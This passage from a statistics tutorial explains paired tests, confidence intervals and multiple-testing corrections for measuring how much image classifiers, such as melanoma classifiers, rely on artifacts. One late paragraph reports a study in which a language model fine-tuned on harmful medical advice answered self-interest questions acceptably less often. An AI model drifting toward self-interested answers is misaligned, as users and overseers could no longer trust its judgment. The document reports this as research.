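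ViT-B/16 was the least affected of the biased networks, and the only one whose average output did not cross the threshold. It also lost the least accuracy on test images without patches, about 4 points versus 6 to 8 for the others. The two results agree, but the sample was only ten melanomas, and the score, like any measure based on probabilities, depends on how certain a network was to begin with.

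### Size and lost evidence

The shape of a size curve depends on whether size is measured by width or area. Doubling the width of a square patch quadruples its area, so a response proportional to area curves upward when plotted against width. Classifiers also usually shrink photographs before processing them. Penzel and Denzler's skin networks, for instance, work on images of 224 by 224 pixels. A small mark on a large photograph may almost vanish when the photograph is shrunk, which would flatten the start of the curve.

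A small artifact can have a strong effect. Evtimov and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and altered an average of 22 of the 3,072 pixel values in each training image in a pattern that depended on its class. Networks trained on these images reached at most 40% accuracy on unaltered photographs, compared with more than 70% after ordinary training.

Skin researchers have studied artifact size using dark corners, black microscope frames like those that Mikołajczyk and colleagues inserted. In *Dark corner artefact and diagnostic performance of a market-approved neural network*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues added small, medium and large dark corners to photographs of 60 malignant and 173 benign lesions. Small and medium corners hardly changed the classifier's performance. Large ones lowered specificity from 96.5% to 87.9%, so a net 15 more benign lesions were misclassified.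 They also raised sensitivity from 90.0% to 96.7%, so four more malignant lesions were detected. The AUC was almost unchanged, at 0.961 without corners and 0.962 with large ones.

These results look like a threshold between medium and large corners, but the scores may have started to rise at smaller sizes without crossing the cut-off. Plotting the average score against corner size would show whether they did.

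Collections of real photographs with different corner sizes can't replace such a series. Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023), in *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal*, trained a melanoma classifier on photographs without dark corners and tested it on others grouped by the size of their corners. They then painted out the corners with two algorithms and retested the classifier. Where the table gives two values, there is one for each algorithm.

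| Corner size | Specificity, corners present | Specificity, corners painted out | Sensitivity, corners present | Sensitivity, corners painted out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.32 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.87, 0.86 |
| Medium | 0.24 | 0.26, 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.90, 0.88 |
| Large | 0.01 | 0.43, 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.81, 0.72 |

Each row contains different lesions. With the corners present, specificity is 0.31 lower in the row with large corners than in the row with small ones. But within the last row, specificity on the same photographs is 0.42 to 0.49 lower with the corners than without them. The rows also differ when the corners are gone, so the lesions themselves, or the painting, account for part of the pattern.

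This classifier was trained on images without dark corners, so it could not have learned to associate them with melanoma. Pewton and colleagues link its predictions to the dark brown or black colour of many melanomas. A classifier can therefore respond strongly to an artifact's size because the artifact resembles genuine evidence or is unfamiliar, as well as because of a false correlation in the training data.

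They also trained a classifier on photographs with realistic artificial corners added to both classes. Although its accuracy on real photographs with large corners was 0.60, compared with 0.51 for the original classifier, large corners now moved the answers towards "benign", the opposite of their original effect. On these photographs, its specificity was 0.80 and its sensitivity only 0.39. When they painted out the corners, specificity fell to 0.58 or 0.70 and sensitivity rose to 0.60 or 0.49, depending on the algorithm.

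Larger artifacts cover more of the image, so a size curve mixes reliance on the artifact with the loss of evidence beneath it. The two can be separated by repeating the series with a control patch of plain skin tone, matched in size and position. Subtracting the control's shift from the artifact's shift at each size removes most of the effect of covering. Another option is to place the artifact away from the lesion and end the series before it reaches the lesion's edge. An opacity series also helps, because the covered area stays the same and the lesion remains partly visible until the artifact is fully opaque.

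### Moving the artifact

To test the effect of position, the tester keeps the patch's size and opacity fixed, inserts it at each point of a grid, and maps the resulting shifts in the classifier's output. A uniform map suggests that the model reacts to the patch wherever it appears. A peak in one place suggests that the model learned to respond to the patch mainly there, though the shift could also be larger because the patch stands out more against that part of the image or covers something important.

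Sometimes the artifact is the object's position. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on test images with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing when position no longer matched shape, because it had learned where the objects were instead of what they looked like. Since an object always has a position, no copy of the image can be free of this artifact, so a pair consists of the same object in two places.

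In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (AAAI 2026) added artifacts to four standard image sets. They placed a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in every training image, at a different position for each class. In a second design, they changed the brightness of one region according to the class. They measured how much a network's accuracy differed between test images with the same artifacts and ordinary ones.

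For the white square, accuracy was almost perfect with the artifact and much lower without it. The difference was smallest for convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and largest for vision transformers, which cut an image into tiles and compare them. Transformers normally add a code to each tile that marks its position. Without this code, their results were much closer to those of convolutional networks, as one would expect if the code helps them learn where the square is. According to the paper's summary, however, transformers without position codes ignored the real image features most. The paper compares network types separately only for the white square, so the summary may refer to the brightness artifact.

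An earlier and longer version, *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025), also compares the cross-entropy loss on the two test sets, which reflects the networks' confidence as well as whether they are right. The ranking was the same. Reliance on the artifact grew with longer training and with larger learning rates (larger adjustments at each training step).

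Neither version moves the square at test time. A drop in accuracy without the square shows that a network relies on it, but not whether the network uses its position. The square covers 1.6% of a 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 picture, so a tester could insert it at each of 64 non-overlapping places in turn. If the network labels a picture of a ship "dog" whenever the square is where dogs had it in training, it has learned the position. Averaging over all 64 places would hide this, because the square is associated with a different class in each of the ten places used in training.

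Position tests also need controls, because moving a patch moves its edges and changes what it covers. *Patch Shortcuts* (2021) inserted image pieces that its method had identified as shortcuts and compared them with random pieces. The shortcut pieces worked in a wider range of positions. To measure how much the inserted edges contributed, the study also tested the same pieces with their pixels shuffled, which keeps the colours but destroys the pattern, and with every pixel replaced by the average colour.

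*How does Watermarking Affect Visual Language Models in Document Understanding?* (2025) uses a similar test for models that answer questions about documents. It places a watermark in the centre, in the top left corner or at five scattered points, and keeps the total area, colour and transparency the same. A plain rectangle in the same place as the text controls for the effect of covering part of the page. But each of the five scattered marks is smaller than a single mark, so the scattered version changes mark size as well as position.

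### How often the artifact appeared in training

The dose in a paired test is different from the artifact's frequency in training. A tester can vary the dose with a single trained model, but testing the effect of frequency requires training a new model for each value. A dose-response curve shows how strong the artifact must be to change a model's output, while a frequency curve shows how common it must have been in training for a model to learn to use it.

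*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* trained networks on images of horses and zebras, varying the share of zebra images that had a watermark. The watermarks had the same size and colour, and each was placed in a randomly chosen corner. Each network was tested on clean images and on a set with watermarked zebras. When 25% of the training zebras had watermarks, accuracy differed by 3.6 points between the two sets. At higher shares, the difference grew to 50 points, the result for the network described earlier that relied on the watermark alone.

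Heatmaps showed the watermark's influence earlier than accuracy did. Once its share reached about 15%, the watermark ranked among the most influential of 12 image parts. The eyes also ranked highly, so the networks had learned to use the watermark alongside genuine features. Accuracy did not reveal this partly because the watermark agreed with the label, so it could only correct predictions for the few zebras that a network misclassified without it.

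*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with a patch added to a different share of the dog images for each network. It then tested them on ships with the same patch, so that the patch contradicted the label. As the share of patched dogs grew, accuracy fell on ships with the patch and on dogs without it. The networks had learned to associate the patch with dogs and its absence with other classes.

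The artifact's strength during training is a separate variable. Evtimov and colleagues printed a watermark on every CIFAR-10 training image, so the artifact's frequency was fixed at 100% and only its opacity could vary. When the watermarks had an opacity of 0.5 and contained digits that identified the class, the networks' accuracy on clean images fell below 40%.

A tester can combine the two kinds of curve by measuring the flip dose of each network in a frequency series. Two networks may misclassify the same ships at full opacity, and so have the same accuracy there, even though one needs a patch at 90% opacity to make these errors and the other needs only 30%. The second network's lower flip dose would show that it reacts to much fainter patches.

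## Paired tests and confidence intervals

The patch lowered the melanoma logits of the ten invented lesions by 1.2 on average. This figure is exact for these ten lesions, because a classifier with fixed parameters returns the same output each time it is given the same input. A different ten lesions might have given an average change of −0.3 or −2. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) therefore treats the test items as a random sample from a larger population, and notes that without this assumption there would be nothing to test.

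### Why pairing reduces the uncertainty

The variance of a shift depends on the variances of the two outputs and on their covariance, which is positive when lesions that score high on one copy also score high on the other:

Var(Δ) = Var(*z* artifact) + Var(*z* clean) − 2 Cov(*z* artifact, *z* clean).

For the ten lesions, Var(Δ) is 7.73 + 8.04 − 2 × 6.91 ≈ 1.96. The standard error, which measures how much the mean shift would typically vary between samples of *n* lesions, is √(Var(Δ)/*n*), or 0.44 here.

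If the tester had used ten lesions with patches and ten different lesions without, the covariance would have been zero. The standard error would have been √(15.78/10) = 1.26, so a difference of −1.2 would have been less than one standard error from zero. Matching the precision of the paired test would take about eight times as many lesions in each group.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the same formula for two language models that answer the same questions, and recommends paired comparisons wherever possible. Pairing usually helps less there, because two models' answers agree less closely than one classifier's answers to the same photograph with and without the artifact. Across 40 comparisons of language models, Kotawala found that a paired test needed about half as many questions as an unpaired one.

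### Testing the average shift

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the artifact has no effect. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is at most 0.05.

The null hypothesis of the paired t-test is that the mean shift in the population is zero. The test statistic, *t*, is the mean shift divided by its standard error, and comparing it with the t distribution gives the p-value. For the ten lesions, *t* = −1.2/0.44 = −2.71 and *p* = 0.024. The 95% confidence interval for the mean shift runs from −2.2 to −0.2.

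The t-test assumes that the means of repeated samples would follow roughly a bell curve. That is doubtful for ten lesions, of which four showed no shift and one shifted by 4. The result also depends on the scale, since the same test on the probability shifts gives *p* = 0.052.

The sign-flip test doesn't need a bell curve. It goes back to chapter III of R. A. Fisher's *The Design of Experiments* (1935). Its null hypothesis is that the shifts are symmetric around zero, so that a shift of −4 was as likely as one of +4. The test has four steps:

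1. Compute the size of the mean shift, ignoring its sign.
2. Flip the signs of the individual shifts in every possible combination. With *n* pairs there are 2*ⁿ* combinations.
3. Recompute the size of the mean for each combination.
4. The p-value is the share of combinations that give a mean at least as large as the observed one.

The shifts for ten lesions have 1,024 possible combinations of signs. Four of the shifts are zero, so flipping their signs changes nothing, and the mean reaches 1.2 in either direction only if the other six shifts all have the same sign. This happens in 32 combinations, so *p* = 32/1,024 = 0.031. The probability shifts give the same p-value because they are zero for the same four lesions and negative for the other six.

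With 40 pairs there are more than a trillion combinations, so software draws some at random. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses 10,000 draws and counts the observed result as one more draw, so the p-value can't be exactly zero.

*Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) shows that the sign-flip test's p-value can't fall below 2/2*ⁿ*, because reversing all the observed signs always gives a mean of the same magnitude. Pairs with zero shift don't help lower the p-value, so at least six pairs must shift before the test can reach 0.05.

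Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, from *Individual Comparisons by Ranking Methods* (Wilcoxon, 1992, reprinted from 1945), uses the ranks of the shifts instead of their sizes. The tester drops the pairs with zero shift, ranks the rest by absolute size, adds up the ranks of the positive and negative shifts separately, and compares the two sums with those from every combination of signs. In the ten-lesion table, the negative ranks add up to 21 and the positive ranks to 0. Only two of the 64 combinations are this lopsided, so *p* is again 0.031.

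Wilcoxon later advised dropping the zero differences. The statistician John Pratt proposed ranking them with the others before dropping them, which gives the same p-value here. According to the encyclopedia article *Wilcoxon signed rank test*, neither method is always better.

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) runs both the sign-flip test and Wilcoxon's test on the same differences as a check. This check is limited because Wilcoxon's test, like the sign-flip test, assumes the differences are symmetric (StatsDirect, *Wilcoxon's Signed Ranks Test*). They are symmetric if the classifier treats both copies alike apart from random effects of the editing. A small p-value is therefore good evidence that the artifact affects the classifier, but weaker evidence that the mean shift differs from zero, since the shifts could be asymmetric and still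 average zero.

Rank-based tests can also miss reliance that is concentrated in a few images. Model B shifts by −8 on 20 of 1,000 melanomas and not at all on the others. If editing also added small random shifts to the other 980, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the sign-flip test would typically give a p-value below 0.001. Wilcoxon's test would typically give about 0.3, because it weights each shift by the rank of its size, and a shift of −8 ranks only slightly higher than a shift of −1.

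### Testing flips

McNemar (1947), in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions*, gave the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes. For correctness, the null hypothesis is that harmful and repairing flips are equally likely, so that accuracy is the same on both copies. Pairs that are right on both copies or wrong on both don't count. The remaining flips then behave like tosses of a fair coin. With *h* harmful and *r* repairing flips, the exact two-sided p-value is

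*p* = 2 × Σ C(*h* + *r*, *i*) / 2^(*h* + *r*), summed over *i* from 0 to the smaller of *h* and *r*.

C(*h* + *r*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* of the *h* + *r* flips, and the p-value is capped at 1. The ten-lesion table has two harmful flips and one repairing flip, so *p* = 2 × (1 + 3)/8 = 1.0.

The tester can use the same formula for the direction of the flips, with *h* as the number of flips towards the attacked class and *r* as the number away from it. All three flips went towards "benign", so *p* = 2 × 1/8 = 0.25.

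With many flips, testers often use an approximation, *z* = (*h* − *r*)/√(*h* + *r*), and compare *z* with a bell curve. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared this approximation with the exact test in 9,595 hypothetical scenarios with no real effect. At a threshold of 5%, the exact test gave false alarms in only 2.0% of cases on average, so it often misses real effects. The approximation's false alarm rate averaged 4.3% and exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, though never by much.

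They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its type I error rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. *TRIAGE*, a guide to reporting on clinical AI, also describes it as often preferred for small and moderate samples. For the flip directions in the ten-lesion table, the mid-p value is 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125.

A paired test can sometimes give a clear result even when a paper doesn't report the number of flips in each direction. In the study of surgical ink by Winkler and colleagues, the fall in specificity has a p-value below 0.00001 for every possible split of the flips. The rise in sensitivity came from one melanoma and has *p* = 1.0.

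### Why the tests disagree

| Test on the ten lesions | Null hypothesis | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test, logits | The mean shift is zero | 0.024 |
| Sign-flip test, logits | Shifts are symmetric around zero | 0.031 |
| Wilcoxon's test, logits | Shifts are symmetric around zero | 0.031 |
| Exact test, flip direction | Flips go either way equally often | 0.25 |
| McNemar's test, correctness | Accuracy is the same on both copies | 1.0 |

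The shift tests use the six lesions whose logits moved, all in the same direction. The test on flip direction uses only the three whose logits crossed the threshold, so its two-sided p-value cannot be below 0.25, the probability that three fair coin tosses all land the same way.

McNemar's test on correctness also has only three flips, but more data would not necessarily make it agree with the other tests. A test set ten times as large, with the same proportions, would have 30 flips towards "benign" and none away from it, for a p-value of about two in a billion. Of those 30 flips, 20 would be harmful and 10 repairing, which still gives *p* = 0.10 for correctness. If the harm to malignant lesions and the gain on benign ones cancelled exactly, McNemar's test on correctness would usually give no significant result, however large the test set, so it is better to test each class separately.

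### Bootstrap intervals

The formulas above cover means and counts. The bootstrap, from Efron's *Bootstrap Methods* (1979), gives an interval for almost any measure, including the ratio of two flip rates or the fall in AUC. For paired data it has four steps:

1. Draw *n* pairs at random from the *n* in the test set, with replacement, so that some pairs appear more than once and others not at all. Always keep the two copies of a lesion together.
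2. Recompute the whole measure on the drawn pairs.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the 95% interval.

The bootstrap interval for the mean logit shift of the ten lesions runs from −2.1 to −0.4. It is narrower than the t-test's interval and, with so few pairs, probably too narrow. The problem is worse for bootstrap p-values, which are commonly calculated as twice the share of resampled means at or beyond zero. Here a resampled mean reaches zero only if all ten draws land on the four lesions whose logits did not change, which has a probability of 0.4¹⁰. The bootstrap p-value would be 0.0002, compared with 0.031 from the sign-flip test.

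*Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle email, uses McNemar's exact test for correct-or-wrong outcomes and the bootstrap for other measures. It avoids the bootstrap for correct-or-wrong outcomes because fewer than ten answers changed between right and wrong in 20 of its 114 comparisons.

When three of ten lesions flip, Wilson's formula, which is designed for proportions, gives an interval of 11% to 60% for the flip rate. The bootstrap gives 0% to 60%, although the rate cannot be zero once three lesions have flipped. The bootstrap also cannot produce a shift larger than the largest one in the sample, so it gives little information about the worst case. It does much better in larger samples. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 pairs, its false alarm rate stayed within one percentage point of the intended 5%.

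### Did the correction reduce the shift?

Suppose developers correct the classifier from the ten-lesion table without changing its clean logits. The next table gives invented shifts for the corrected model.

| Lesion | Shift, uncorrected | Shift, corrected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| M2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M3 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| M4 | −4 | −1 | +3 |
| M5 | −3 | −2 | +1 |
| B1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
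| B2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B5 | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| **Mean** | −1.2 | −0.3 | +0.9 |

The sign-flip test gives *p* = 0.031 for the uncorrected model's shifts and *p* = 0.5 for the corrected model's. This change from significant to non-significant does not alone show that the correction worked. A correction that changed only B1's shift to +1 and B2's to 0 would also have raised the p-value, to 0.19, even though the patch would still have moved M4 and M5 as far as before.

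The right procedure is to test the last column of the table. Both models saw the same pairs, so each lesion gives one change in shift, and the null hypothesis is that these changes are symmetric around zero. Six changes are positive and none are negative, so *p* = 0.031. The t interval for the mean change runs from 0.2 to 1.6. For the correction that affected only B1 and B2, the same test gives *p* = 0.5.

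The test needs both models' logits on the same scale, because a procedure that halved every logit would also produce six positive changes and *p* = 0.031. Standardised shifts avoid this problem. When bootstrapping the change in standardised shift, the tester should recompute both models' standard deviations in every resample, since they are also estimates.

Flips don't depend on the scale, so the two models can also be compared by their flips, using McNemar's test. The test uses only the pairs that flip in one model but not in the other. Here lesions M4 and B5 flip only in the uncorrected model and no lesion flips only in the corrected one, so *p* = 0.5, even though the flip rate fell from 30% to 10%. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) uses this form of the test to compare how often six language models changed their verdicts on the same 30 court cases.

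### When a test finds nothing

The p-value of 0.5 for the corrected model doesn't show that its reliance on the patch is gone. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, puts the general rule simply: a tester who does not reject the null hypothesis makes no claim at all. With ten lesions, a test can miss a sizeable shift. Kotawala's formula for the number of pairs that gives an 80% chance of detecting a mean shift *δ* is

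*N* = (2.8 × standard deviation of the shifts / *δ*)².

For a shift of 0.5 and the uncorrected model's standard deviation of 1.4, this gives about 61 lesions.

To show that the mean shift is small, the tester has to start from the null hypothesis that it is at least as large as some margin. This is called equivalence testing. Before seeing the results, the tester sets the margin to the largest shift that would not matter in practice. Two tests at the 5% level then check whether the shift is above the lower limit and below the upper one. Both tests reject their null hypotheses when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between these limits.

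For the corrected model, this interval runs from −0.78 to 0.18. It includes zero but also extends beyond the margin of ±0.5, so ten lesions are too few to tell whether a gap remains. If 60 lesions had the same mean shift and spread, the interval would run from −0.48 to −0.12. The model would then pass because the whole interval is within the margin, although a small shift would remain.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval, so that readers can apply their own margin. For the corrected model, that range is ±0.78. Kaplan compares the ranges with a margin of 5 percentage points but acknowledges not having fixed it before the measurements. Researchers can prove that they made a choice before measuring by publishing a cryptographic hash of it beforehand, a short code that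 would not match if anyone later changed the text. Mohammad and Younis did this with several of their predictions.

Kaplan's results also show how much a finding of "no difference" depends on the test conditions. A language model trained on medical advice that was 75% harmful gave acceptable answers to questions about self-interest 1.2 points less often than a model trained on good advice, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero. When Kaplan switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, the gap was 30.4 points. Similarly, an equivalence test with one size of patch doesn't establish equivalence for larger patches.

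Equivalence of the mean also does not rule out strong reactions in a few photographs. Model B would easily pass with a margin of 0.5, since the 90% interval for its mean shift runs from about −0.22 to −0.10. The tester should therefore also set a limit on the flip rate.

Often no pair flips. If the true flip rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no flip in *n* independent pairs is (1 − *f*)*ⁿ*. This chance falls below 5% once *f* exceeds 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n*. After 100 pairs without a flip, we can therefore be 95% confident that the flip rate is below about 3%, but this does not rule out a model that flips on 2% of lesions. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 pairs without a flip. The exact interval of Clopper and Pearson (1934) uses the same reasoning, and its two-sided version gives an upper limit of about 3.7/*n*.

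The bound applies to lesions like those in the test set. For flips towards the attacked class, *n* should count only the pairs that could flip that way.

### Pairs that are not independent

All these calculations assume that the pairs are independent. Physician's Weekly describes a test of a skin classifier on seven sets of photographs of the same 130 lesions, without scale bars or with bars from different manufacturers. That makes 910 photographs, but a lesion that is hard to diagnose in one set is hard in all seven. Counting each photograph with a scale bar as a separate pair would therefore make the intervals too narrow.

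When pairs come in groups of *m*, the variance of the mean grows by a factor that Kotawala calls the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0 when shifts within a group are no more alike than shifts from different groups, and 1 when they are identical. Five copies of each of 100 lesions make 500 pairs. With an ICC of 0.6, the design effect is 3.4, so those 500 pairs give about as much precision as 147 independent pairs. Miller found that the correct standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage was three times the one that ignored the grouping.

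The simplest solution is to average the shifts within each group first, which gives the tester one number per lesion, and then use any of the tests above. Mohammad and Younis, for example, pasted four differently worded sentences onto their images and averaged the errors. Alternatively, the tester can bootstrap whole groups instead of single pairs. Kaplan had six paraphrases of most questions and resampled whole questions, and the library described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) resamples groups in the same way. For the sign-flip test, the tester flips the signs of all the shifts in a group together.

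An archive may also contain several photographs of one patient, showing the same skin and perhaps taken with the same camera. Each patient then forms a group, which includes any copies of their photographs with different artifacts. If 100 pairs without a flip came from only 20 patients, and the classifier tended to respond similarly to photographs of the same patient, the limit on the flip rate could be as high as 3/20, or 15%.

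The choice of groups can change the conclusion. In a benchmark with 14 subjects, Kotawala found two language models whose scores differed by 6.6 points. About 430 questions seemed enough to detect the difference, but a few subjects produced most of it, so taking the subjects into account raised the number to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. Grouping the questions by difficulty instead of subject left even more pairs of models too close to distinguish.

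Reusing a few artifact exemplars creates a different kind of grouping. A tester who pastes the same five rulers into 1,000 photographs learns little about rulers in general, because rulers can differ a lot in how many predictions they flip, as Mikołajczyk and colleagues found. If the tester treats the ruler as the unit, there are only five values, and the p-value of a two-sided sign-flip test can't go below 0.0625. The tester can lower that minimum by adding a sixth ruler, but not by adding photographs.

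Each shift in this design is measured on one photograph with one ruler, so the shifts can be grouped by either. One approach is to resample photographs and rulers separately in each bootstrap draw and average the shifts over the resulting combinations. *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026) develops permutation tests for data with overlapping groupings like these and only a few groups of each kind.

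The training run matters in the same way when the claim is about a procedure. Two models trained on the same data can differ because of the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Comparing one corrected model with one uncorrected model shows whether those two models differ, but not whether the correction would work again. Flip rates can vary widely between training runs, as they did among Xing and colleagues' most biased classifiers.

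Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, recommends training both versions with each of several seeds and testing the per-seed differences. In Du's experiment on news headlines, a small change to the training improved accuracy by an average of 1.03 points over three seeds, with a bootstrap interval from 0.76 to 1.20. An unpaired t-test gave *p* = 0.003, but a sign-flip test on the paired differences gave 0.24. The lowest possible *p*-value for the sign-flip test with three seeds is 0.25, and Du's figure is slightly lower only because the sign combinations were drawn at random. Du considers this caution desirable and expects more power with five or more seeds. However, the minimum with five seeds is 0.0625, so a two-sided test at the 5% level needs at least six.

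When a vision-language model chooses words at random, its answer can differ between two runs on the same picture, which adds another source of variation. Miller suggests removing this variation by using the probabilities of the answer words, or reducing it by averaging several answers to each question. Running the model twice on the clean copies shows how many answers flip without any artifact.

### Testing many artifacts at once

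If a classifier ignores all 20 artifacts being tested, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one test gives *p* < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. At this threshold, the exact test on flip direction needs at least ten flips, and ten are enough only if they all go in the same direction.

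Holm's *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (1979) gives the same guarantee and never detects fewer effects. With *m* tests, the tester sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. Benjamini and Hochberg's *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (1995) is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects. It compares the *k*th smallest p-value with 0.05 × *k*/*m* and reports every effect up to the largest p-value that passes. The next table applies both methods to invented results.

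| Artifact | *p* | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Ruler | 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Ink | 0.018 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Frame | 0.041 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Hair | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without correction, four artifacts have a significant effect. Bonferroni's method keeps only the patch, Holm's keeps the patch and the ruler, and Benjamini and Hochberg's keeps the patch, the ruler and ink. Holm's method is the better choice for a public claim that a classifier relies on a particular artifact. Benjamini and Hochberg's is more lenient and suits a first search, where missing a real problem is worse than investigating a false one. Its original guarantee assumes independent tests, but tests of several artifacts on the same lesions are not independent because they share the same clean copies.

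A correction for multiple tests has to count the unpublished tests too. Chandrahas compared nine language models on a public benchmark and corrected for all 36 pairs, not just the eight pairs of neighbours in the ranking. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant. In *Decision-Centric Research* (2026), which compares models that make decisions for scientific agents, 28 of 30 comparisons with one rival had p-values below 0.05 before Holm's correction, and 26 did after it.

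Upper limits on flip rates also need adjusting when a tester checks several artifacts. Suppose the tester runs *n* pairs for each of 20 artifacts and no pair flips. For all 20 limits to hold at once with 95% confidence, each must rise from about 3/*n* to about 6/*n*.

*Maya a1* (2026), a study of how the order of the options affects a decision model, tested ten gaps without correcting for multiple comparisons. Instead, it required a p-value below 0.01 and a difference of at least 5 points, and set both limits before computing the results of its attempted fixes. With the p-value limit alone, the chance of at least one false alarm among ten tests could be as high as 10%. The minimum difference lowers that chance and rules out effects that are statistically significant but too small to matter.
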